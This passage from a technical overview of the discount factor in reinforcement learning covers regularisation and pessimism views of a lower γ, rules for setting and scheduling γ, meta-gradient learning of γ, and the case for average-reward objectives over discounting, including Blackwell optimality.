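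These random problems probably favour short horizons, since each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and the effects of a choice soon fade. But a similar pattern appeared in RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The agent had an accurate simulator and planned by sampling possible futures, using 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision. With each number of samples, an intermediate planning depth collected the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

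### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Statisticians often prevent overfitting with regularisation, which adds a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Amit and colleagues proved that in temporal-difference learning, lowering γ is exactly such a penalty. Some algebra turns the usual change in V(s), α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], into

α(γ/γ_e) · {[(γ_e/γ)r + γ_eV(s′) − V(s)] − [(γ_e−γ)/γ]V(s)}

The expression in the first square brackets is an ordinary temporal-difference error at the evaluation discount, with every reward multiplied by γ_e/γ. The subtracted term pulls V(s) towards zero, with the same effect as a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γ_e−γ)/(2γ). (This λ is unrelated to the one in generalized advantage estimation.) For γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by 10%, the step size shrinks by about 9%, and λ is 0.05. In the first section's example, with V(s) = 5, r = 1, V(s′) = 6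 and α = 0.1, both forms of the update raise the estimate by 0.14.

The penalty applies whenever the algorithm updates a state, so it is strong for states that appear often in the data and absent for states that never appear. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly. They tested this on random 4 × 4 grids, where the task was to estimate the values of a fixed policy, and compared a lower γ with L2 regularisation, the standard penalty on the squares of a model's parameters. A lower γ helped most in three situations:

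- The agent had few data.
- The data covered the states evenly.
- The environment was slow to move away from its starting region, so that a short run showed only part of it.

The benefit of a lower discount factor was smaller when the data were uneven or the environment was fast-moving. L2 regularisation performed about as well throughout, and in a policy-learning test, combining the two could do considerably better than using either alone.

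They also trained neural-network agents on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by undiscounted reward. The best γ was around 0.99 at 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer steps. However, the results varied widely between robots, and L2 regularisation sometimes helped more than lowering γ, especially with the least data. This weakens the case for γ as a learning aid, because L2 regularisation may give the same protection against overfitting without shortening the agent's horizon.

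### Where the penalty falls

A later interpretation of a lower γ makes this drawback clearer. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows that planning with a lower γ gives the same best policy as planning with altered transition probabilities. In the altered model, the agent jumps with probability ε at every step to a random state, drawn from the same distribution whatever the current state and action.

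A short proof for uniform jumps appears in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Let c be the average value of the state the agent jumps to. The value of an action in the altered model is

r + γ_e[(1−ε)E[V(s′)] + εc] = (r + γ_eεc) + (1−ε)γ_eE[V(s′)]

The term γ_eεc is the same for every state and action, and adding a constant to all rewards does not change the best policy. Dropping this term leaves an ordinary problem with the discount factor (1−ε)γ_e. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore acts as though it had a 9% chance per step of landing in a random state.

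This is an odd assumption to make everywhere. Statisticians who distrust a small sample normally add a fixed number of imaginary observations, whose influence fades as real ones accumulate. A constant 9% chance instead adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action tried 10 times gets one and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a prior that regularises more strongly where there are more transition data, which is where the estimates need it least. Amit and colleagues' penalty is also weakest for rarely visited states.

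### Learning from fixed datasets

Poor estimates are most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It may overvalue an action that the data barely cover, and it cannot correct the estimate by trying the action. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They lower the estimated value of uncertain actions or keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset.

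Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a lower γ can help offline learning. For an algorithm that is already pessimistic, they derived a bound with the same structure as Jiang and colleagues' bound, plus a measure of how well the dataset covers what the best policy would do. Small datasets and poor coverage both favour a lower γ.

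A lower γ can also be a source of pessimism. Suppose the jump in the altered model, which happens with probability ε, goes to the worst possible destination instead of a random one. The same algebra applies, so the policy that does best in this worst case is the best policy at the discount factor (1−ε)γ_e. This effect is useful when the dataset is large and has good coverage and the algorithm has no other form of pessimism. Hu and colleagues report that experiments on small problems and on D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, supported both effects. But pessimism through γ is crude, because the assumed risk is the same for an action with thousands of records as for one with three.

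### When the agent cannot see the full state

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that the earlier bounds are loose because they ignore the task's structure. Their own bound accounts for how much actions affect the next state and how much the values of different states vary. For example, if actions have no effect on the next state, even γ = 0 loses nothing.

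Limited sensors can have a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand took 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. For each version, they found the discount factor above which the agent's best policy no longer changes. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the lower this threshold tended to be. An agent that saw the same thing in every state could use γ = 0, because no action could change what it observed.

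They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a cart, with noise added to the sensor readings. Without noise, γ = 0.98 was the best of five values. With moderate noise, a lower value could do better, and with heavy noise no value worked. The experiment used one simple task and ten agents per setting, so it does not establish how far γ should be lowered for other tasks.

### A case where lowering γ did not speed up learning

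*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) reports a result that counts against the view that γ aids learning. The agent had to cross a large grid from a start to a goal 20 columns away, with a cliff in between. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, while falling off the cliff gave a reward of −100 and returned the agent to the start. After each move, wind had a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent three cells towards the cliff.

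Changing γ changed the optimal path. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth about 0.00001 now, so even a small risk of falling outweighs it, and the best route takes a long detour to avoid the cliff. At γ = 0.99, the same reward is worth about 8, and the best route is shorter and riskier. Yet across ten values of γ from 0.3 to 0.99, the agent needed about the same amount of training to approach the optimal path.

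The finding conflicts with the common expectation that a lower γ makes learning faster. That expectation is correct for dynamic programming, where each sweep multiplies the error bound by γ. This agent used Q-learning and first had to find the goal by trial and error. Repeated updates then spread knowledge of the reward backwards from the goal. The result is probably flat because γ affects the size of the values but has little effect on how fast they spread.

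The study is consistent with the evidence that a lower γ can produce better policies from limited data. Zhou and colleagues compared each agent with the optimal path for its own γ, so they measured how quickly it learned that path, not how good the path was. The agent also stored a separate value for every state and action, had 600,000 steps of training and faced little randomness, so the errors that a lower γ is supposed to reduce were probably small. Under these conditions, lowering γ changed the agent's goal without speeding up learning. Returning the agent to the start at random moments during training did speed up learning, without changing the optimal path.

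## How designers choose and adjust the discount factor

Designers mostly treat γ as a setting to tune. They start from a conventional value, adjust it to the length of the task, and keep whichever value leads to the best score, which is usually calculated without discounting.

### Values in use

The default discount factor is usually 0.99. DQN, the 2015 program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, used this value, and *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still used it to train DQN on 30 Atari games. The agent in that paper chose an action every four frames, so its effective horizon of 100 steps was about seven seconds of play. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, used 0.997 on Atari. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which presents an Atari agent called BBF that learns from little experience, adopted 0.997 as its final value because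 MuZero had used it.

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in 2019, had a much longer horizon. Its designers raised the horizon from 60 seconds of game time to 840 seconds during training (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) derives γ from the episode length for simulated robot hands and arms. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) derives γ from the length of a time step.

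| System or study | Task | γ | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Atari games | 0.99 | 100 |
| OpenAI Five (2018–2019) | Dota 2 | 0.998, rising to 0.9998 | 450, rising to 6,300 |
| MuZero | Atari games | 0.997 | 333 |
| BBF (2023) | Atari games | 0.97, rising to 0.997 | 33, rising to 333 |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Atari games | 0.99 | 100 |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Simulated robots | 0.975 to 0.995 | 40 to 200 |
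| Palenicek and colleagues (2026) | Robot manipulation | 0.95 to 0.995 | 20 to 200 |
| Holme and colleagues (2026) | Rocket engine model | 0.2 to 0.975 | 1.25 to 40 |

These values are hard to read as statements of what the designers wanted. Lee and colleagues used 0.99 for six of their eight robot tasks, but 0.995 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.975 for Ant, a four-legged one. Hopper's horizon is five times as long as Ant's, though both robots only have to move forwards. Lee and colleagues changed the two values "to reduce performance volatility", and the standard algorithm then scored better than it did with 0.99. The score was the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode.

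OpenAI Five is only an apparent exception. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains the final γ, 1 − 1/6300, as a way to favour winning and destroying towers over short-term gains such as kills, but winning mattered just as much earlier in training, when γ was lower. At the start of an average 40-minute game, a win has a weight of about two millionths with a horizon of 180 seconds, and about 6% with a horizon of 840 seconds. The agents could still learn to win because they also received rewards for intermediate successes.

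### Setting γ from the length of an episode

Palenicek and colleagues use a rule that they credit to the designers of TD-MPC2, an earlier robot-learning algorithm. For an episode of T steps,

γ = (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), limited to the range from 0.95 to 0.995

The fraction equals 1 − 5/T, so the effective horizon is a fifth of the episode. The fraction is 0.95 for T = 100 and 0.995 for T = 1,000, which are the two limits on γ. A 50-step episode therefore gets 0.95 instead of 0.9, and any episode longer than 1,000 steps gets 0.995.

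The rule requires no knowledge of the designer's preferences, or even of the rewards. It also discounts heavily. At the start of an episode, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.006 when T is 100 and 0.007 when T is 1,000.

This could matter in tasks that reward only success. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 receives a single reward of 1 when it succeeds. A plan certain to succeed at step 100 is worth 0.0059, while one with a 10% chance of success at step 50 is worth 0.0077. The agent would prefer the second plan, even though it fails nine times out of ten. Palenicek and colleagues judged most of their tasks by success rate, so such a preference would be a side effect of training. On the remaining tasks they measured how quickly the robot finished, which gives some reason to favour early success but does not determine a particular γ.

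### Setting γ from the length of a time step

The robot controller in the first section needed a higher γ when it acted more often. In general, if each step lasts Δt and the desired horizon is H, the agent needs a horizon of H/Δt steps:

1/(1−γ) = H/Δt, so γ = 1 − Δt/H

OpenAI Five acted once every four frames, or every 0.133 seconds. A horizon of 180 seconds is 1,350 such steps, which gives γ = 1 − 1/1350, or about 0.9993. An agent that acted on every frame would take 5,400 steps in the same time, so γ would have to be about 0.9998. If the designers kept γ at 0.9993, the horizon would shrink to 45 seconds.

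Holme and colleagues applied this formula to a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which waves of burning fuel travel around a ring-shaped chamber. The agent adjusted the fuel pressure in separate segments of the ring to change the number of waves. The researchers varied the time between actions from 0.25 to 8 units of simulation time and kept the horizon at 10 units, roughly the time that burnt fuel takes to be replaced, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2. With a fixed γ of 0.9, the horizon would have ranged from 2.5 to 80 units. They report that the agent trained better with a fixed physical horizon than with a fixed γ.

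The formula preserves the total weight of the future, measured in time, but not the weight of each reward. A reward 8 units away has 44% of its full weight with steps of 0.25, but only 20% with a single step of 8. To keep the weight at every delay the same, a designer would use γ = e^(−Δt/H), which is 0.45 for the long step. The two formulas give nearly the same γ when a step is a small part of the horizon, as in most applications.

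With either formula, some step lengths are still harder to learn from than others. Over the same 10 units, an agent with steps of 0.25 takes 40 actions and has to work out which of them caused a later reward.

### Raising γ during training

Some designers start with a short horizon and lengthen it as the agent improves. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with DQN. Every 250,000 steps they applied

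γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ_old)

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it must have started near 0.95. They hoped that a low γ would limit the spread of errors while the network's value estimates were still poor.

After 20 million steps, the average score over five runs was 64% higher than with a constant γ of 0.99 in Q*bert, 18% higher in Enduro and 12% higher in Beam Rider. It was about the same in Breakout. The average was also higher in Seaquest, but that improvement is less convincing because two runs scored above 11,000 and the other three scored about 2,600, below every run with the constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low γ reduces exploration and can leave the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

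Most of the benefit seems to have been faster learning. By 50 million steps, the lead in Q*bert had shrunk to 8%, and the lead in Seaquest had disappeared. Combining the schedule with a falling learning rate raised scores in all six games tested, but that result does not isolate the effect of γ. The experiment also did not test a constant γ below 0.99, so a lower average γ might explain some of the gain. When γ continued to rise beyond 0.99, the network greatly overestimated its future rewards and scores fell sharply.

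*Bigger, Better, Faster* cites this work as the reason for BBF's schedule and reports that raising γ from 0.97 to 0.997 worked better than using a fixed value. The rising γ probably made a modest contribution, since *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks it seventh in importance among BBF's ten main design choices, well behind a larger network and more updates per observation.

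A schedule can also protect an agent from the random value estimates of a new network, which are included in the update target r + γV(s′). *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a robot that began with γ = 0, so that it learned only from immediate rewards. It reached its final γ after 10,000 iterations, when the network had some experience on which to base its estimates.

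The designers of OpenAI Five tested longer horizons on an agent that was already skilled, since they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. They resumed its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. In a second full training run, Rerun, they raised the horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds. Rerun still won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and the designers concluded that the original run's increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important.

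### Learning γ from experience

A schedule requires the designer to decide in advance how γ should change. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm adjust γ while the agent trains. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent updates its network parameters from θ to θ′, using one batch of experience and the current γ.
2. The algorithm estimates dθ′/dγ, how the new parameters would have differed if γ had been slightly different.
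3. It tests the updated policy on another batch, using a fixed reference discount γ′. The result is a loss J′, which is lower when the policy does better.
4. It changes γ in the direction that would have reduced this loss.

By the chain rule, the change in γ is

Δγ = −β · (∂J′/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

where β is a small step size. To keep γ between 0 and 1, the algorithm actually adjusts a number x and sets γ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

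Xu and colleagues used a small chain of states that alternated between a reliable reward of 0.1 and a random reward with an average of zero. They let γ differ between states and set γ′ to 1. The algorithm learned a high γ in the states with reliable rewards and a low γ in the noisy ones, where cutting off the return removed more noise than useful information.

They then tested a single adjustable γ on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, where 100% is the level of a human player. Tests with "human starts" begin from a position in a human's game, and tests with "no-op starts" begin with a random number of idle steps.

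| Fixed γ, or reference γ′ | Test | Fixed γ | Learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Human starts | 144% | 233% |
| 0.99 | No-op starts | 192% | 281% |
| 0.995 | Human starts | 212% | 268% |
| 0.995 | No-op starts | 257% | 276% |

The largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline. Raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the learned γ achieved at a reference of 0.99. Compared with a fixed γ of 0.995, learning γ added 56 percentage points from human starts but only 18 from no-op starts.

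Xu and colleagues also had to give the current γ to the network as an input, because value estimates for the old γ become wrong when γ changes. Without this input and with a reference γ of 0.995, the median score from human starts was 183%, worse than with a fixed γ.

Meta-gradients remove only part of the designer's choice, because someone still has to pick the evaluation discount, γ′. The algorithm uses a separate discount, γ, for training.

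### When a longer horizon makes learning less stable

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied a task for which the default discount factor of 0.99 was too low. The agent controlled a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions. The search had to find a hidden string of n bits, and at each step the agent chose how many candidates to try. Theorists had already derived a good policy for this problem, which gave the study a reliable benchmark.

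With that policy, a search takes about 67 steps for n = 50 and about 150 for n = 100, so a horizon of 100 steps is long enough only for n = 50. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested five values of γ with DDQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. The table shows the average number of candidates tested, divided by n, for the best policy found; lower is better.

| Policy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
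|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN, γ = 0.9 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 8.21 |
| DDQN, γ = 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, γ = 0.995 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 7.20 |
| DDQN, γ = 0.9998 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 6.13 |
| DDQN, γ = 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 6.03 |
| Theorists' policy | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.30 |
| Best known policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.75 |

At γ = 1, DDQN beat the theorists' policy at all three problem sizes, but its training remained fairly unstable, and it often found good policies that then got worse. PPO gained much less from a high γ. It did best on small problems with rescaled rewards, and no value of γ made it reliable on large ones. The variance of its returns stayed near 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1, consistent with the previous section's formulas. An automated search over PPO's settings chose γ = 0.986, which made training steadier but did not generally improve the policies.

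Nguyen and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration because untried actions keep their higher initial estimates. With this change, DDQN learned fastest and most steadily at γ = 0.99, and raising γ to 1 worsened the results from 5.44 to 5.63 for n = 100 and from 5.99 to 6.28 for n = 300. One likely reason is that subtracting b from every reward lowers the value of an endless task by b/(1−γ). For b = 3, that is 300 at γ = 0.99 and 15,000 at γ = 0.9998, though the effect is smaller when episodes end. The goal in both sets of experiments was to find the string in as few trials as possible, but the best γ was 1 with the original rewards and 0.99 with the shifted ones.

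## The case for average reward in place of discounting

Because designers usually score the finished agent without discounting, *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes the discounted objective as a "crutch" for maximising long-term average reward. Naik and colleagues argue that in continuing tasks designers should maximise average reward directly. For a policy π, this is

r̄(π) = lim_{n→∞} (1/n) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n]

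Their main argument is that the usual discounted objective no longer defines a best policy once the agent relies on function approximation.

### Discounted values only partly order policies

Under the usual definition, a policy π* is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state:

v_π*(s) ≥ v_π(s) for all states s and all policies π

Discounting compares policies state by state. If one policy has a higher value in some states and a second policy has a higher value in others, neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is a partial order.

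The gaps in the ranking of policies don't matter if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Naik and colleagues cite a 1959 proof by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus that at least one policy then has the highest value in every state. With function approximation, the agent's model may be unable to represent such a policy.

Consider a machine that is either cool or hot, and that a controller can run fast or slowly. Running it fast earns more while it is cool but tends to heat it up:

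| Speed | Reward when cool | Reward when hot | Chance of being cool at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| Slow | 2 | 1 | 80% |

At γ = 0.5, the best policy is to run fast when cool and slowly when hot, which is worth 6.15 from the cool state and 3.85 from the hot state. Suppose the controller's model gives the same output in both states. Always running fast is worth more than always running slowly from the cool state (4.8 versus 3.8) but less from the hot state (0.8 versus 2.8).

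Choosing the speed at random does not help. The controller's best policy is to run fast 78% of the time if it starts in the cool state, and never to run fast if it starts in the hot state. No representable policy is best from both states, so "the best representable policy" has no definite meaning.

Naik and colleagues expect this to be the normal situation with function approximation. But their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much reward agents lose because of the ambiguity in practice.

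### Averaging over visited states removes γ

To compare any two policies, a designer needs a single number for each, such as a weighted average of its values across states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by d_π(s), the fraction of time that the agent spends there in the long run. If the agent's state follows this distribution at one step, it also does so at the next:

d_π(s′) = Σ_s d_π(s) P_π(s, s′)

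where P_π(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. Let r_π(s) be the expected reward in state s, so that r̄(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s), and let J(π) be the weighted average of the discounted values. Substituting the Bellman equation gives

J(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) v_π(s)
= Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s) + γ Σ_{s′} [Σ_s d_π(s) P_π(s, s′)] v_π(s′)
= r̄(π) + γ Σ_{s′} d_π(s′) v_π(s′)
= r̄(π) + γJ(π)

and therefore

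J(π) = r̄(π)/(1−γ)

The machine example confirms this. Always running fast keeps the machine cool 20% of the time and earns 0.8 per step on average. Its average value is 0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is 0.8/(1 − 0.5). Always running slowly earns 1.8 per step and has an average value of 3.6.

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so J ranks them by average reward at every γ, even γ = 0. Under the top-ranked policy, the controller runs fast 22% of the time and earns about 1.89 per step.

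Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the identity by symmetry in section 10.4 of their textbook, which Naik cites for it. In an endless run, each reward has weight 1 in the return from the step just before it, γ in the return from one step earlier, γ² in the return from one step earlier still, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ) for every reward, so averaging the returns only multiplies the average reward by that constant. Naik and colleagues, including Sutton, note that the argument works for any fixed weights on delay with a finite sum. It fails for hyperbolic discounting, whose weights have an infinite sum.

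### Why ordinary algorithms still depend on γ

In each state, Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value and ignores how that choice changes the weights d_π. It therefore does not maximise J, so the identity does not imply that every discounted algorithm maximises average reward whatever its γ. Naik and colleagues point out that this conclusion would be absurd, since γ clearly changes what Q-learning does.

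In the two-loop task at γ = 0.8, for example, the values average 1 along the left loop and 2 along the right loop, but in the state where the agent chooses between them, going left has the higher value. The right loop's high values are in the states just before the reward, which the agent reaches only by going right.

A formula in Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, shows what is missing. If a policy has adjustable parameters, the gradient of its average reward is the sum of two terms. One contains the discounted action values, and the other is

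(1−γ) Σ_s d_π(s) v_π(s) ∇log d_π(s)

which accounts for the effect of the parameters on where the agent spends its time. Algorithms usually drop this second term because ∇log d_π is hard to estimate. An algorithm that kept both terms would maximise average reward at any γ. Naik and colleagues accept that discounting could have a place in such an algorithm, where γ would be only a tuning parameter.

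### Blackwell optimality and the critical discount

A designer could try to avoid the problem by setting γ very close to 1, and a theorem supports this. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also maximises average reward.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy is a set of linear equations. Its solution in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stays the same once γ is close enough to 1.

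The critical discount is the value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, distinguish it from the point above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. They illustrate the difference with three plans, each of which ends in a state that gives no further reward:

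- The first plan gives 1 at once.
- The second gives 0, then 6, then −8.
- The third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

The first plan is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards, but at γ = 0.75 the third plan is also worth 1. An algorithm that used 0.75 could return the third plan, which is not Blackwell-optimal, so the critical discount is 0.75. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, overlooked this distinction.

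They also derived the first upper bound on the critical discount that needs no assumption about which states lead to which. Suppose that all transition probabilities and rewards are whole multiples of 1/m, and that no reward is larger in size than r_∞/m. With |S| states, the critical discount is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N], N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| · r_∞ · m^{2|S|} · 4^{|S|}

For the nine-state two-loop task, η is about 10⁻¹³², although the true critical discount is about 0.84. The bound is useful in theory because linear programming can still solve such a problem in polynomial time, but no learning algorithm could use a γ this close to 1.

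Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved the bound enormously. They use the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). In a task with n states, whole-number rewards no larger in size than W, and probabilities with common denominator M, the critical interest rate is at least

1 / [4W · M^{n−1} · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the two-loop task this is 1/2016, so any γ above about 0.9995 is certain to be high enough.

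When transitions are random, however, the critical discount can be extremely close to 1. In a ten-state version of one of Allamigeon and colleagues' constructions, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives 1. The gamble leads to a trap, where the reward is −1 at every step forever, if nine unlucky transitions occur in a row, each with probability 1/10. The chance of this is one in a billion per gamble, so the agent declines the gamble only if its effective horizon is at least about a billion steps.

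Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, point out that the computation needed to solve a discounted problem grows with 1/(1−γ). When the agent must learn the transitions from experience, the bounds they cite for Q-learning methods grow with the cube of 1/(1−γ), which is 10²⁷ for the gamble.

### Why a very high γ does not settle the matter

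Most tasks are far less extreme than the gamble, but the designer of a learning agent still cannot look up the critical discount. Naik and colleagues write that it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance. They add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small grid whose critical discount was about 0.83. Lower values of γ produced worse policies, and higher values slowed learning. In Zhou and colleagues' cliff experiment, by contrast, the speed hardly changed. Values near 0.83 gave both a good policy and fast learning. But the critical discount also varied with the number of states and the size of a reward, even among tasks of the same kind, so a value found on one task may be wrong for another.

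With function approximation there is a further difficulty, because Blackwell's proof compares finitely many deterministic policies. The machine's controller can choose any probability of running fast. Its best choice depends on γ and on the starting state as follows:

| Objective | Best share of fast running, starting cool | Best share of fast running, starting hot |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 78% | 0% |
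| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 28% | 19% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| Average reward | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The two starting states give different results for every γ below 1, but the difference soon becomes unimportant as γ rises. Optimising from the cool state loses 29% of the achievable average reward at γ = 0.5 and less than 0.5% at γ = 0.9. In tasks like this, where the effects of an action fade quickly, a moderately high γ is a good substitute for average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly notes that raising γ works particularly well when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

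### A fixed start makes discounted return a proper objective

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is true only of the state-by-state definition. A designer can specify a distribution μ over starting states and maximise

J_μ(π) = Σ_s μ(s) v_π(s)

*When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) defines its objective as the performance of a policy deployed from a state drawn from the distribution μ. This gives every policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared.

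Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it for continuing tasks. The agent may never return to its starting states, they argue, so these states deserve no special treatment. A formula in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how strong the emphasis on the start is. J_μ equals 1/(1−γ) times the expected reward when each state has the weight

(1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

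At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps receive 63% of the total discount weight, and all steps after the first 1,000 together receive about 0.004%. An agent with limited capacity would do best to use nearly all of that capacity on its earliest steps.

This reply shows that J_μ is often a poor choice for a long-lived agent, but not that J_μ is ill-defined. J_μ is the right objective when γ represents a real hazard or interest rate, so the case against discounting applies only to tasks where γ is used for convenience.

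### What average reward leaves out

Average reward has a weakness of its own, since anything that happens only for a finite time has no effect on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik's three plans have undiscounted totals of 1, −2 and 8/9, but all three have an average reward of zero. Every policy in an episodic task also has an average reward of zero if the designer models the end of the episode as a state that gives no reward forever.

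Dewanto and Gallagher handle episodic tasks by adding a transition from the end of each episode back to a starting state, which makes the average reward depend on what happens within episodes. However, this average is per step, so an agent that maximises it may prefer short episodes. If the return to the start takes one step, an episode that earns 10 in 10 steps has an average of 0.91, while one that earns 50 in 100 steps has an average of 0.50. A designer who cares about the score per episode would want the longer episode.

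Another solution is to use further criteria to break ties. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a state splits into

v_π(s) = r̄(π)/(1−γ) + ṽ_π(s) + e_π(s, γ)

where ṽ_π(s) is the differential value, the extra total reward that state s leads to compared with the long-run average, and e_π(s, γ) shrinks to zero. Among policies with the same average reward, the designer can prefer the one with the highest differential values. If a tie remains, the error term supplies further criteria, and in a task with n states the comparison needs at most n − 1 of them after average reward to identify a Blackwell-optimal policy.

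Average reward can still need such tie-breaking when every policy keeps returning to every state, although Dewanto and Gallagher say it does not. Suppose that state B gives a reward of 2 and leads to A. In A, one action gives 0 and leads to B, while another gives 0.5 and leads to A or B with equal probability. Whichever action the agent always takes in A, it keeps visiting both states and earns exactly 1 per step on average. But starting from A, always taking the second action has a higher discounted value at every γ below 1, for example 9.66 against 9.47 at γ = 0.9.

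A more serious problem is that real deployments end, and average reward is a good guide only if they last long enough for the agent's reward per step to approach its long-run average. In the gamble with the one-in-a-billion trap, an agent that always gambles eventually falls in, so its average reward is −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by waiting. Over a million steps, though, the gambling agent would earn about 900,000 with less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the trap, while the waiting agent would earn nothing.

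### Which states the agent can reach

The derivation of J(π) = r̄(π)/(1−γ) assumes that a policy has the same average reward regardless of the starting state. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which adopts average reward because of Naik and colleagues' argument, explicitly requires that, under every policy, the probability of being in each state converges to a value that does not depend on the starting state.

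A rover that can get stuck in either of two valleys violates this condition. Each policy then has a separate average reward for each valley, and one policy may do better in the first valley while another does better in the second. Average reward therefore gives only a partial order over policies, which is the same objection that Naik and colleagues raise to discounting. The designer would again have to specify a starting distribution.

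Many average-reward methods assume that the task is unichain, which means that each policy has only one group of states that it keeps revisiting. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking this assumption is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, even when the designer knows every transition probability, which a learning agent does not.

Average reward can also jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step forever, and another earns the same but has a 0.1% chance per step of permanently breaking the machine. The first has an average reward of 1, while the second has an average reward of 0, as it would for any nonzero risk. At γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 100 and 91, and the gap closes smoothly as the risk falls.

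## How average-reward algorithms work

Average-reward algorithms keep their value estimates finite by subtracting the average reward from every reward, instead of discounting with γ. A value is therefore only how much better or worse than average the agent can expect to do. The agent does not know the average in advance, so it has to learn it along with the values, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they do this.

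### Differential values and their Bellman equation

The differential value of a state is the total amount by which the rewards that follow it exceed the policy's average:

ṽ_π(s) = E[(R₁ − r̄(π)) + (R₂ − r̄(π)) + (R₃ − r̄(π)) + …]

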